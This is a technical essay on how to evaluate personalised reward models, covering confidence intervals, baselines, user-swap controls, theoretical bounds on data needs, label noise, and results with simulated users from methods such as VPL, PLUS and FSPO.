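The results table in *One Adapts to Any* lists a 1.1% improvement for unseen PRISM users. This is a relative gain, from 64.5% to 65.2%, or 0.7 percentage points. Nam and colleagues claim a 25% improvement for PLUS, their method based on written summaries, and that figure also needs checking to see whether it is relative or in percentage points.

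### How much of a difference is noise

An accuracy measured on 1,000 pairs is an estimate, because another 1,000 pairs would give a slightly different figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy p on n independent questions as

√(p(1 − p) / n).

An accuracy of 60% on 1,000 pairs has a standard error of 1.55 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 3 points, so it runs from 57% to 63%.

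Results for pairs from the same user are not independent. If the model predicts Greta's taste poorly, it will probably get many of her pairs wrong. Suppose the 1,000 pairs come from 50 users with 20 pairs each. If the results for any two pairs from one user have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the overall accuracy is 1 + 19ρ times what it would be with independent pairs. Even a ρ of 0.1 makes this factor 2.9 and widens the interval from ±3 points to about ±5. With one pair from each of 1,000 users, the interval would be ±3 points again, so testing more people usually helps more than testing more pairs per person.

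The usual correction is a clustered standard error, which estimates these correlations from the data. Miller calculated it for DROP, a reading test with several questions on each passage, and got three times the uncorrected value. For another reading test, the correction added only 10%. For a personalised reward model, each user should be one cluster. This also accounts for the correlation between pairs from the same ranking or conversation, because they come from one person.

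Many papers instead report the spread over repeated training runs, which is usually much smaller. Ryan and colleagues report both kinds of interval for language models that judge PRISM pairs. Resampling the test data gives about ±1.2 points for judges based on Llama models, while five repeated runs give ±0.3 to ±0.4 points for judges based on Qwen models. The repeated runs all use the same test data, so their spread doesn't measure how much the result would change with different people.

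Comparing two models on the same pairs requires a paired test, which looks only at how their predictions differ on each pair. This reduces the noise that comes from some pairs being easy or hard for any model. Suppose a personalised model gets 63% of 1,000 pairs right and an unpersonalised baseline gets 60%. They give the same prediction on 900 pairs, and on the other 100 the personalised model is right 65 times and the baseline 35 times. A paired test gives a difference of 3 points with a margin of ±2, so the gain is probably real. If we treated the two scores as separate measurements, the margin would be ±4.3, and the difference could easily be noise.

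That calculation again treats the pairs as independent. To account for the grouping of pairs by user, we can subtract the baseline's accuracy from the personalised model's accuracy for each person, then calculate the average and standard error of those differences. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for such paired and clustered comparisons.

### What to compare the model with

A high accuracy does not show where the accuracy came from. The pairs may be easy, or the model may have learned what nearly everyone in the dataset likes. Separating these explanations takes several comparisons, where "backbone" means the pretrained model that each method builds on:

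| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Unpersonalised baseline against an off-the-shelf reward model | The benefit of training on this dataset without any information about individuals |
| Personalised model against an unpersonalised baseline with the same backbone and data | The benefit of information about the user |
| New personalised model against equally well-tuned personalised baselines | The benefit of the new method over earlier ones |
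| Oracle model against the personalised model | What the model has still not learned about the user |
| The same model with the user's own representation and with another user's | How much the predictions depend on this particular user |

A test needs an unpersonalised baseline, because otherwise gains from ordinary training can be mistaken for gains from personalisation. Eldagla and colleagues tested their own method on Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from people in five countries. The method splits each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part. It was 3 points more accurate than an off-the-shelf reward model, but setting every personal part to zero changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so almost all of the gain came from the shared part.

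The baseline should also be trained without user information, because hiding that information from a model trained to rely on it can exaggerate how useful it is. When Romanova and colleagues hid users' histories from their trained model, accuracy fell by 4.8 points. A separate model that had never seen a history was only 2.3 points behind the full model, so hiding the histories made them look about twice as useful as they were. It is also a mistake to give user information to a model that has not learned to use it. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, normally leaves out the user's profile because adding it to standard models makes their predictions worse.

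It is hard to give every method the same training data, because some methods need past examples from each user and others do not. Ryan and colleagues' unpersonalised reward model does not need them, so they trained it on the unfiltered datasets, leaving out only the test users' test pairs. The model had therefore already trained on those users' adaptation sets. This is a sensible way to build a strong baseline, but we cannot use its lead over a method trained on less data to measure the effect of ignoring the user.

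Differences in backbone can have a similar effect. The 0.7-point gain in *One Adapts to Any* comes from a version of its method, MRM, that uses a newer pretrained reward model than most of the baselines do. With the older reward model, MRM's lead on unseen PRISM users is 0.4 points.

For a fair comparison, earlier personalised methods need as much tuning as the new one. In Eldagla and colleagues' experiments on Community Alignment, LoRe reached 99.5% accuracy on its training pairs but only 61% on held-out pairs, which means it had largely memorised the training data. Their method reached 72.5% on training pairs and 67% on held-out pairs. They used 33 runs to tune their method, including how strongly it penalises large weights. For LoRe, they ran the published code with the setting they considered most favourable to it. A version of LoRe with a comparable penalty might do better, so this result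 is weak evidence against its basic design.

An oracle model shows how much room for improvement is left. Eldagla and colleagues know the true preferences of their simulated users, and in one test an oracle that used those preferences got every pair right. A single reward shared by all users got 52%, and rewards fitted to each user got 91%, so personalisation closed about four-fifths of the gap between the shared reward and the oracle. Nobody knows the true preferences of real people, so an oracle for them has to use what they say they want. A model that learns from their choices could beat that oracle if their choices don't match what they say.

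### Giving the model the wrong user

Suppose the model predicts Ruth's choices from Omar's user representation. If its accuracy stays the same, Ruth's own representation wasn't improving its predictions. If accuracy falls, the representation matters, but it may still not be useful. For example, an unpersonalised baseline and the model with Ruth's representation might both get 62%, while the model with Omar's gets 55%. Using Omar's representation lowers accuracy by 7 points, even though Ruth's own gives no improvement over the baseline.

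Romanova and colleagues found something similar in their news task. Replacing a user's history with a random person's lowered accuracy by 10.1 points. But the model trained without histories was only 2.3 points worse than the one with the correct history, so most of the drop came from adding a wrong history rather than from losing the correct one.

A random person's history also tends to cover different subjects. When the model was given only the category labels of the six articles, the gap between the user's own history and a random one was still 86% of its original size. Romanova and colleagues therefore added a stricter control that replaces the user's history with one from a user with similar articles. For users in the training data, their own history was 3.2 points better than a similar user's. For unseen users the advantage was only 0.65 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.2,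 even though a random person's history was 7.9 points worse than their own. The random swap alone would have suggested that the model had learned a lot about new users. *Less Is Personal* (2026) tests user profiles for text generation with a similar range of replacements, including other people's records that match the original in content.

Ryan and colleagues used a swap to test whether the personas their method writes are specific to each user. PRISM participants had stated what they most wanted from a chatbot, and a language model judged whether each persona strongly matched a participant's statement. Personas written by the largest model matched their own user's statement 56% of the time and a random user's 46% to 47% of the time. The personas therefore contain some information about the individual, but nearly half would also fit a random user.

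Eldagla and colleagues ran the swap on reward models by predicting each user's held-out choices with a reward fitted to that user, then with one fitted to a randomly chosen other user. For simulated users, the user's own reward was 40 points more accurate on average. For real people in PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was about zero. A random swap is a lenient test, and it still showed no benefit from using a real person's own reward, so there was no benefit for a stricter swap to explain. The model had also trained on other choices by these same people, which should have made their choices easier to predict than those of someone new.

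The real users might have supplied too few choices. To check this, Eldagla and colleagues planted artificial preferences in the PRISM data, giving two groups of users opposite tastes. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so that is enough data to detect a strong, simple preference. Real tastes may be weaker or more complicated than the planted ones, and this method could have missed them.

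## What a few comparisons can reveal about a person

In Eldagla and colleagues' test with planted tastes, 15 pairs per user were enough when the preference was strong and simple. In general, the number of pairs a model needs depends on how reliably each choice reflects the person's taste and how many different tastes the model has to tell apart.

### Telling two types apart

Suppose every user is either like Ruth, who prefers short answers, or like Omar, who prefers long ones, and the two types are equally common. Greta makes a few choices. Each one points to her true type with probability 0.7, independently of the others, so the best guess is the type that most of her choices point to. After three choices, the guess is right if at least two of them point the right way:

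0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 ≈ 78%.

The guess is right 84% of the time after five choices and 95% after fifteen. A second choice does not improve accuracy on average, because it either agrees with the first or cancels it out. If three choices all point the same way, the guess is 93% certain, but if they split two to one, it is only 70% certain, the same as after a single choice.

The model's accuracy also depends on how consistently Greta follows her type. If she does so in 70% of her choices, even a model that knew her type for certain would predict only 70% of them correctly. After three choices, the model's accuracy on the next one is 0.78 × 0.7 + 0.22 × 0.3 ≈ 61%, and after five it is 63%. An unpersonalised baseline would get 50%.

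The baseline does much better when one type dominates. If 90% of users are like Ruth, a model that assumes everyone is like her gets the type right 90% of the time without using any of their choices. A model that does use the choices should guess Omar's type only if at least three more of them point to Omar than to Ruth. After three choices, this rule gets the type right 91% of the time, but it recognises only 34% of users like Omar.

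These figures also assume that every choice helps to tell Ruth from Omar, but the two agree about many pairs. Suppose the types are equally common again, they disagree about only 30% of pairs, and choices on those pairs point to the right type 80% of the time. Five of those pairs would identify the type with 94% accuracy, compared with 77% for five pairs picked at random. This is why Shenfeld and colleagues choose their questions carefully, and why their estimate of 10 to 20 answers may be too low when the choices come from ordinary use.

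### More than two types

Real tastes differ in more than one way. PAL, for example, describes each person by K weights on prototypes that all users share. Chen and colleagues prove upper limits on the error of such a model. Let N be the number of training users, m the number of comparisons that each user makes, and D the number of values in a response's embedding. On new pairs from seen users, the expected loss exceeds that of the best model of this form by at most about

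√((D² + KD + KN) / (Nm)),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. For an unseen user who also makes m comparisons, the limit is about

√((D² + DK²) / N) + √(K / m).

The last term is the error from estimating the new user's weights. With twice as many prototypes, the user must make twice as many comparisons to keep this term the same. Halving the term with the same number of prototypes takes four times as many comparisons. Chen and colleagues contrast this with an earlier result for a model without prototypes, where the number of comparisons per user grows with the embedding dimension D instead of the number of prototypes K. An embedding often has thousands of values, while PAL may use only a handful of prototypes, so PAL needs far fewer comparisons from each user.

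The other term covers errors in what the model learned from the training users. D² is divided by Nm for seen users, so more comparisons from the same people help, but by N alone for unseen users. In this bound, a developer can't make up for having too few people by collecting more labels from each of them.

Neither formula gives a useful guarantee for current datasets. With the 4,096-value embeddings that Bose and colleagues use, D² is about 17 million. With 1,500 training users, the number who took part in PRISM, the first term for unseen users exceeds 100, though the loss in the theorem is never more than 1. The result is useful for showing which quantities matter. The proof also assumes that the shared mapping is linear and that the items in each comparison are spread evenly over a sphere. Two chatbot answers to the same prompt are usually similar, so a real comparison may reveal less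 than the proof assumes.

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) shows the effect of that similarity by bounding the number of questions its method needs to find a user's favourite among several candidate responses. The bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of features describing a response and to the inverse square of the reward gap between candidates, down to a chosen tolerance. Our two-type example behaves similarly. If each choice points the right way with probability 0.6 instead of 0.7, the underlying reward gap is about half as large, and reaching 84% takes about 23 choices instead of five.

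### More people or more labels

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* derives a more general bound, which does not depend on prototypes. It limits how far a model's average loss on the training data can be from its average loss on the whole population. With N users and m labels from each, the difference is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

(1 / 3N) × [g + √(g² + 18gN(V_within / m + V_between))], where g = ln(2 / δ).

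V_within measures how much the loss varies among one user's pairs, averaged over users, and V_between measures how much the average loss varies between users. Extra labels per user reduce only V_within's contribution to the bound, so with a fixed set of users the bound never reaches zero. As the number of users N grows, the bound falls to zero in proportion to 1/√N, even if each user labels only one pair.

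To get a sense of the sizes, suppose the loss runs from 0 to 1, V_within is 0.04, V_between is 0.01 and δ is 5%:

| Users | Labels per user | Limit on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 100 | unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

The first, third and fourth rows all use 10,000 labels. Getting one label from each person would give the tightest bound, but it would be useless for learning to personalise, because no labels would be left to check how well the model had adapted. The bound limits how misleading the training loss is, but an accurate training loss can still be high.

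The bound can cover adaptation to new users if we treat the adaptation step as part of the model. Training must then include that step, as it does in MRM but not in LoRe. Each training user therefore has to supply enough labels for an adaptation set, plus at least one more label.

A second bound in the same paper covers the model that training selects. It grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate models, and there are more candidates when a model's scores can differ between users. If all users have the same taste, the extra candidates are no better than the best unpersonalised one, so the personalised model may need more data to match the unpersonalised baseline. If users disagree, the best personalised candidate can be much better, and this improvement may outweigh the need for more data.

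### Which people the training data needs

Ten thousand users with the same preferences would reveal very little about anyone whose preferences differ. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) studies what kind of variety is needed among users. The paper uses a weighted-sum model in which user i's reward is λ_i · φ(x, y), where φ contains the base functions shared by all users and λ_i contains user i's weights.

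Suppose the learned base functions are off by g(x, y). The reward for user i is then off by λ_i · g, and the average squared error across users is

E[(λ_i · g)²] = gᵀGg, where G = E[λ_i λ_iᵀ].

Kang's condition requires this error, when also averaged over prompts and responses, to stay above a fixed positive value for every alternative model that has nearly the right user weights but misidentifies the best response often enough to matter. The condition holds if G has full rank, which means that the users' weights together cover every direction.

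Suppose a reward model has two base functions, brevity and explanation, and every training user gives each a weight of 1. If the model scores a response 1 too high on brevity and 1 too low on explanation, the errors cancel for these users, so no amount of their data would reveal the mistake. But Greta cares only about brevity, so her reward for that response would be 1 too high. Adding some training users who care only about brevity and others who care only about explanation would reveal the mistake.

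The base functions still don't have to be unique, because changing the weights can compensate for changing the functions. The data only has to determine which rewards the functions can produce in combination.

Kang studies a simple learner that always favours the responses that currently score highest. Kang proves that when the diversity condition holds, the total reward this learner loses by ranking the wrong response first stays finite, however long it runs. With a fixed dataset, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. When the condition fails, the total loss grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Kang therefore calls user diversity necessary and sufficient.

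The proofs assume that the weighted-sum model is correct, that the set of users is finite, and that for every user and prompt one response has a higher reward than every alternative by at least a fixed margin. The margin rules out near-ties, which are common in practice. It also seems to undermine the claim that diversity is necessary. If two candidate models give every user almost the same rewards, the margin guarantees that they rank the same response highest. Combined with Kang's other technical assumptions, this appears to rule out the cases in which diversity fails. Indeed, the theorem for fixed datasets does not list diversity among its assumptions.

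For new users, the example with brevity and explanation is more instructive than the theorem. Kang counts losses only for the people in the fixed set, whose rewards are still correct despite the mistake in that example. The mistake does affect a newcomer like Greta. Unseen users need the full-rank condition, or at least training users whose weights cover every direction that a newcomer's weights might take. Neither condition establishes how few comparisons would be enough. In Kang's simulation of the simple learner, ten users made about 40,000 choices each, or 400,000 in total.

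### A person the model cannot represent

More comparisons help only if some setting of the weights fits the person. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not generalise to users outside the convex hull of its prototypes, the set of all their weighted averages. Suppose tastes differ only in length, and PAL has learned two prototypes, one who likes 100-word answers and one who likes 400-word answers. Greta's ideal is 40 words. The closest the model can get is 100, so however many comparisons she makes, it will wrongly predict that she prefers a 90-word answer to a 40-word one. It will still correctly predict that she prefers 150 words to 300.

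A weighted sum that allows negative or large weights could represent Greta, because her taste is a more extreme version of a familiar one. It would still fail for Tomasz if its base functions ignore citations. Suppose a citation is worth 2 units of reward to him, and two answers differ only in that one has a citation. He will pick that answer 88% of the time, but the model will predict 50%.

To measure how much of a student's taste a weighted sum misses, Puech and colleagues fitted a separate linear model in hindsight to each simulated student in TutorDuel. These models scored 81 to 85 out of 100. Showing each student the best fixed pair of styles, also chosen in hindsight, scored 66 to 76. The researchers' program scored 44 to 48 on the same students, so most of its shortfall came from having to learn from few choices, not from the limits of a linear model. Part of the gap between the fitted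 models and 100 can't be closed, because a perfect score requires predicting when a student's preference changes with the order of the answers. Real people may be harder to fit than these students, whose profiles combine a few listed traits.

### How much a perfect model could gain

Even with unlimited comparisons, personalisation can only improve predictions on contested pairs. Let q_u be the probability that user u picks response A. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* compares choosing a response before and after learning who the user is. For one pair, the difference in accuracy is

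E[max(q_u, 1 − q_u)] − max(E[q_u], 1 − E[q_u]),

with the averages taken over users. If 51% of people firmly prefer A and 49% firmly prefer B, the gain is 49 points. If the split is 90 to 10, it is 10 points.

Suppose 30% of all pairs are contested, and 40% of users disagree with the majority on each of them. An unpersonalised baseline that always predicts the majority's preference is wrong for 40% of users on 30% of pairs, so its accuracy is 88%. A perfect personalised model gets 100%, a gain of 12 points.

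Suppose that 20% of the recorded labels are flipped at random, because people misread an answer or click the wrong button. The perfect model agrees with 80% of the labels. The baseline agrees with 0.88 × 80% + 0.12 × 20% = 72.8%, since a flipped label matches a wrong prediction. The measurable gain is therefore 7.2 points, although the users' tastes have not changed. In general, a flip rate of e multiplies the gain by 1 − 2e.

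A model that has seen only a few choices will gain less. Suppose the same 40% of users are in the minority on every contested pair, and the model places each user on the correct side 78% of the time, as it did after three choices in the first example. Its gain over the baseline is 0.3 × (78% − 60%), or about 5.5 points, but label noise would reduce the measured gain to 3.3 points. A gain of two or three points on real data could therefore come from a method that works fairly well.

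### How often people repeat their own choices

Ordinary preference data cannot tell us whether 20% is a reasonable flip rate. Suppose 60% of users pick A when each of them sees a pair once. Very different populations could produce that result:

| Population | Same choice when asked again | Most that personalisation could gain on this pair |
|---|---|---|
| 60% firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B | 100% | 40 points |
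| Everyone leans towards A and picks it 60% of the time | 52% | 0 points |
| 20% firmly prefer A and the rest pick at random | 60% | 0 points |

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) models this problem by assuming that some people have no strict preference but must choose anyway. It proves that anonymous two-way choices do not reveal how many such people there are, but that letting people abstain makes it possible to estimate their share. Another option is to show people the same pair twice. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes this as a check on annotators, because differences between people cannot explain why one person gives two different answers.

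*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people prefer chatbot responses that use their personal information, also tested how consistent those preferences were. Ten participants judged 75 pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 cases (68%). They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

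If each answer independently departs from a stable preference with probability e, two answers match with probability (1 − e)² + e². With e = 20% this is 68%, so the assumed noise fits the measurement. The same formula gives e = 15% for the stronger preferences and 29% for the weaker ones. A model's accuracy can also exceed the rate at which people repeat their own answers. With 68% agreement, a model that knew everyone's stable preferences would match 80% of the labels.

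The match with 20% is partly luck, because 75 comparisons leave a lot of uncertainty. Even if they were independent, the 95% interval for agreement would run from about 57% to 79%, which corresponds to flip rates from 31% down to 12%. The 12-point gain in our example would then appear as a gain of 4.6 to 9.1 points. Participants could also answer "about the same", and switching to that answer the second time would count as a failure to repeat. If forced to choose, they would sometimes have picked the same response again, so the study may overstate the noise in data where people must pick one response.

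Some PRISM participants happened to score nearly identical exchanges more than once. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 such pairs (20%). One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

This 20% concerns scores given on separate occasions and is not a flip rate, because a participant who scores everything lower on a bad day may still rank the responses in the same order. Many of the repeated exchanges were also greetings, about which few people have any real preference. Still, some of these changes are large enough to reverse a preference between two responses scored 10 or 15 points apart.

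Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that not all inconsistency is random error. Someone who gave a score of 87, and later 54, to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model may have seen the answer first as balanced and then as evasive. A model with enough information about the context could perhaps predict such a change, but our calculation treats it as noise.

The assumption that 30% of pairs are contested is harder to check. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two agreed 71.4% of the time. A model's accuracy could be higher than this, although the paper treats the figure as a practical upper bound. If the experts had the same tastes but each flipped 17% of their labels at random, they would agree at about this rate, and a model that knew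 their shared taste would match 83% of the labels.

Many different shares of contested pairs could produce the same agreement rate. If experts made no random errors and split 60 to 40 on every contested pair, about 60% of pairs would have to be contested to produce 71.4% agreement. If they flipped 17% of their labels at random, no pairs would have to be contested. A 30% share fits if experts flip about 11% of their labels, and the 12-point gain would then be measured as 9.3 points. The flip rate cannot be as high as 20%, because that would limit agreement to 68% even if the experts had identical tastes. The experts also agreed less about the arts and daily life than about law or science, so the possible gain from personalisation probably varies with the topic.

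## Experiments with simulated users

With simulated users, the experimenter sets how often users choose carelessly and how many pairs they truly disagree about, both of which can only be estimated for real people. The experimenter also knows each simulated user's true preferences, and so can check whether a model has learned them.

### How to make a user

The simplest simulated users follow a rule. Poddar and colleagues created a dataset called Pets, in which each response is about a cat, a dog, a bird or a rabbit, and each user has a fixed ranking of the four animals. The two types of user agree about the best and the worst animal but rank the middle two in opposite orders.

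Their other simulated users come from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores each response separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. Suppose response A scores 5 for helpfulness and 3 for honesty, while response B scores 3 and 5. A user who values helpfulness always picks A, and a user who values honesty always picks B. UltraFeedback-P2 contains these two types, and UltraFeedback-P4 has four types, one for each quality.

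Poddar and colleagues removed the UltraFeedback pairs on which all types agree or have no preference. Every remaining pair in P2 is therefore contested, though in P4 two or three types may still agree on a pair. The filter makes differences between methods easier to see, but it makes personalisation look more beneficial than it would be in ordinary use, where users agree about many pairs.

A language model can also simulate a particular person. *PRISM-X* (2026) gives GPT-4o the profile of a real PRISM participant, including demographics and a description of their values, and compares its rankings with the participant's own. In one condition, GPT-4o ranks four conversations that the participant had. In the other, it holds its own conversations with the same four chatbots and then ranks them. The second condition is closer to how researchers would use a simulated user in practice, because in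 the first GPT-4o sees what the real person wrote.

### The first results for VPL

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL, their method that compresses a user's choices into a vector, with the small language model GPT-2 as its backbone:

| Accuracy | Pets, all pairs | Pets, contested pairs | P2 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 94.9% | 63.3% | 49.8% | 53.5% |
| VPL | 100% | 100% | 74.8% | 61.5% |

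VPL beat the Bradley–Terry model by only 5 points on all Pets pairs, but by 37 points on the contested ones, where the two types of user disagree. The four animals make six possible pairings, and only one is contested. If the pairings were equally common, a model that got 63.3% on the contested one and 100% on the rest would score 93.9% overall, close to the 94.9% in the table. The Bradley–Terry model can beat 50% on contested pairs because one type of user supplied more of the data than the other.

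With Llama 2 7B, a much larger backbone, VPL's accuracy on P2 was 76.4% in a single run, against 47.2% for Bradley–Terry.

Every type of user in these tests also appears in the training data, so the tests involve no new tastes. In the UltraFeedback experiments, each user answers two to eight questions from a fixed pool of 100 for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama. An encoder could therefore learn what each answer implies about the user. On P2, a single answer could in principle identify a user's type, because the two types disagree about every question. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on a fixed survey and suggest that later work should use preferences from natural conversations.

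Further experiments simulated careless users by flipping some of the answers that VPL receives about a person. VPL still beat the unpersonalised models when 25% of the answers were wrong, and longer surveys helped. This fits the earlier example with two types, where seven answers that are each right 75% of the time identify the type with 93% accuracy. When half of the answers were flipped, they contained no information about the user, and VPL did no better than Bradley–Terry.

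### PLUS on UltraFeedback

Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) introduced PLUS, which trains a language model to summarise each user. Their paper, *Learning Pluralistic User Preferences through Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuned Summaries*, is an earlier version of the 2026 paper discussed above. They tested PLUS on both UltraFeedback populations with a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model and two to four past choices per user.

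In the published version, PLUS predicts 69.4% of choices on P2 correctly. The Bradley–Terry model gets 58.1%, VPL 58.4%, and an oracle model given the quality the user values gets 69.1%. The summary therefore seems to be as useful to the reward model as the user's actual preference.

The oracle still gets three pairs in ten wrong, even though it is given the user's preferences. Those errors must come from judging the responses, for example from failing to identify which of two answers is more honest. The oracle's score is not a fixed upper limit, since Nam and colleagues found that oracle models on UltraFeedback improved when trained for more than one pass through the data.

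Putting a user's past choices into the reward model's prompt gave 59.6% on P2, hardly better than ignoring the user. Larger reward models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, reached only 61.8% and 61.4% with the same method, well below PLUS, which uses a much smaller reward model.

P4 was harder, with PLUS scoring 62.1% and the oracle 70.6%. In the earlier version, which used a single training run for P4, PLUS scored 61.8%, the oracle 71.4% and Bradley–Terry 52.7%. By those figures, PLUS closes about half of the gap between Bradley–Terry, which ignores the user, and the oracle, which knows what the user values. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the oracle reached between 73% and 74%, but PLUS stayed below 63%. The main difficulty on P4 therefore seems to be working out what the user values rather than judging the responses.

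It is hard to tell users who value honesty from users who value truthfulness with so few choices. If a user picks a response that is both more honest and more truthful than the other, the choice doesn't show which type of user they are. Telling the summariser which four qualities to consider raised accuracy only slightly, from 61.8% to 62.7%.

VPL scored 58.4% on P2 in these experiments, compared with 74.8% in its own paper. Nam and colleagues suggest that representing a user with one vector loses too much information, but Poddar and colleagues got the higher score with one vector too, and with an older language model. The Bradley–Terry result also differs between the papers, at 58.1% and 49.8%, so the data or the mix of users probably differs. Although Nam and colleagues tried several learning rates and batch sizes for VPL, I think the 11-point lead of PLUS is weak evidence against vectors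 in general.

### From cats and dogs to birds and rabbits

For a test on new users, Nam and colleagues used a simpler version of Pets, in which half of the users prefer to read about cats and half about dogs. They trained each model on 1,970 pairs from these users. They then tested the models, without further training, on 200 pairs from users who prefer either birds or rabbits. For each user, the models that personalise from past choices received three of them. The earlier version of the paper gives these results:

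| Accuracy | Cats and dogs | Birds and rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 44.1% | 49.5% |
| VPL | 100% | 44.8% |
| Past choices in the prompt | 100% | 72.5% |
| Summary from an untrained summariser | 96.2% | 85.8% |
| PLUS | 99.8% | 93.7% |
| Oracle | 100% | 100% |

VPL's accuracy fell from 100% to 44.8%, which on 200 pairs is not reliably different from the 50% expected by chance. Training had only required its encoder to separate cat lovers from dog lovers, so nothing would have led it to learn a vector that means "prefers birds".

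The oracle, a reward model trained only on cats and dogs, made no errors when given a plain statement about birds and rabbits. This suggests that most of the remaining errors of PLUS come from its summaries, and it explains why even an untrained summariser did well. PLUS scored 21 points higher than putting past choices in the prompt. Using a written summary accounted for 13 of those points, and training the summariser added the other 8. The 8 points are uncertain, because the results with and without that training each varied by about 4 points across three training runs.

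The test changes the user and the topic at the same time. A bird lover is a new person with a new preference, and the responses are also about animals that were absent from the training data. We therefore can't tell how much of VPL's failure came from representing the user and how much from scoring unfamiliar responses. Separating them would take two further tests:

- People who like short answers could choose between descriptions of cats and dogs, which would be a new preference on an old topic.
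- Cat lovers from the training data could choose between two bedtime stories, only one of which has a cat in it. This would be an old preference on a new topic.

The new preference also has the same form as the old one, unlike Tomasz's wish for sources. A language model has already learned the words "bird" and "rabbit", so it only has to apply the same rule to them.

Pets is also unusual because the preference is about the topic itself. One of the trained summaries describes a user as interested in cat behaviour and not in dogs, which is the information needed to score responses for that user. Success on Pets therefore doesn't show that the summariser can find a preference unrelated to the topic, such as a preference for brevity, in five conversations.

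### Checking the headline percentages

According to the abstract of the published version, PLUS improves on the best personalised method by 25% with new users and topics. The only test of that kind on simulated users is the one with birds and rabbits. The best earlier method in that test puts past choices in the prompt, and PLUS beats it by 21.2 percentage points, or 29% in relative terms. PLUS beats VPL by 48.9 points, or 109%. Neither gain matches the 25% figure, and the earlier version doesn't explain it either, since it has the same three accuracies and its abstract gives no percentage.

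The abstract also claims a gain of 11% to 77% over the Bradley–Terry model. The 11% matches the relative gain on P4 with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 56.3% to 62.5%. The 77% is supposed to come from Pets but does not follow from the published results, since reaching 99.8% with that relative gain would require a starting point of 56.4%. The earlier version instead reports a gain of 126% on cats and dogs, which follows from its table, and 89% on birds and rabbits. Both the 25% and the 77% remain unexplained.

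Relative gains are a poor measure on Pets, and accuracies are much easier to interpret. Half of the users prefer each animal, so an unpersonalised baseline should score 50%, and even a perfect model would gain only 100% over it. The figure of 126% is possible only because the Bradley–Terry model happened to score below chance.

The earlier version has a similar problem with P2. It claims a 22% gain for reward models with 3 billion parameters, but the table gives 19% for the Qwen models and 17% for the Llama models. We get 22% only by comparing PLUS on Qwen with Bradley–Terry on Llama.

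### Larger and more varied populations

Two or four types are very few compared with the variety of real users. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, built much larger simulated populations and trained a chatbot on them. Their method, few-shot preference optimization, puts a user's past choices into the prompt and trains the model to favour the response that this user would prefer. It has no separate reward model. The implicit reward of response y to prompt x is

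r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

where π is the probability that the trained chatbot gives the response, π_ref is the probability before this training, and β sets the scale. In other words, a response has a high reward if training has made it more likely.

Singh and colleagues mostly report win rates instead of accuracy. A language model with access to the simulated user's description compares a response from the trained chatbot with one from the original model, Llama 3.2 3B. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

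One experiment varies how familiar the users are. The chatbot writes reviews of films and books for users who differ in whether they want positive or negative reviews and whether they want short or long ones. The test includes users from training and "interpolated" users, who appear to combine familiar tastes, such as a liking for reviews that are both positive and long. With eight past choices per user, the win rates were:

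| Method | Trained users | Interpolated users |
|---|---|---|
| Past choices in the prompt, no training | 69.1% | 59.1% |
| Training to imitate preferred responses | 65.6% | 70.7% |
| FSPO | 80.4% | 73.6% |
| FSPO with a written user description | 92.3% | 84.6% |

FSPO dropped by about 7 points on the new combinations. Its lead over simple imitation shrank more, from 14.8 points to 2.9. Having the chatbot write a description of the user before answering helped in both cases, which fits with the success of written summaries on Pets.

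In another experiment, Roleplay, Singh and colleagues generated 1,500 personas, 30 for each combination of age, gender and location. All of them are synthetic, although the paper once calls them "real users". FSPO's win rate was 82.6% when both the personas and the questions were absent from training. It rose to 90.3% when the model first wrote a description of the user, almost the same as the 90.9% that the original chatbot achieved when given the true persona.

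Part of FSPO's success doesn't come from personalisation. A chatbot trained with IPO, a standard method for learning from preference pairs, had a win rate of 72.4%, apparently without any information about the user. Its gain over a 50% win rate was about two-thirds as large as FSPO's. The held-out personas also came from the same generator as the training personas, so they test generalisation to new individuals more than to new kinds of people.

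Singh and colleagues then tested the Roleplay model with 50 real people, who labelled some pairs and then compared responses to 11 new questions. The participants preferred FSPO's response to the original chatbot's 68% of the time, and to that of a chatbot fine-tuned on varied responses 72% of the time. The significance test treats every judgement as independent, although each person made several. If judgements by the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the margin of error for 550 judgements would grow from about ±4 points to ±5.5, and the preference for FSPO would still be clear. The study did not include the IPO chatbot, so we don't know how much of the 68% came from adapting to each person and how much from training that would have improved the responses for anyone.

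Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, argue that simulating people by giving a language model a few broad attributes, such as race or preferred response length, produces users with more uniform preferences than real people have. Their benchmark instead derives users from a set of existing reward models and offers many good answers to each prompt, so that different users can prefer different answers. It is designed for cases where each person supplies few choices and the model has to learn from similar users.

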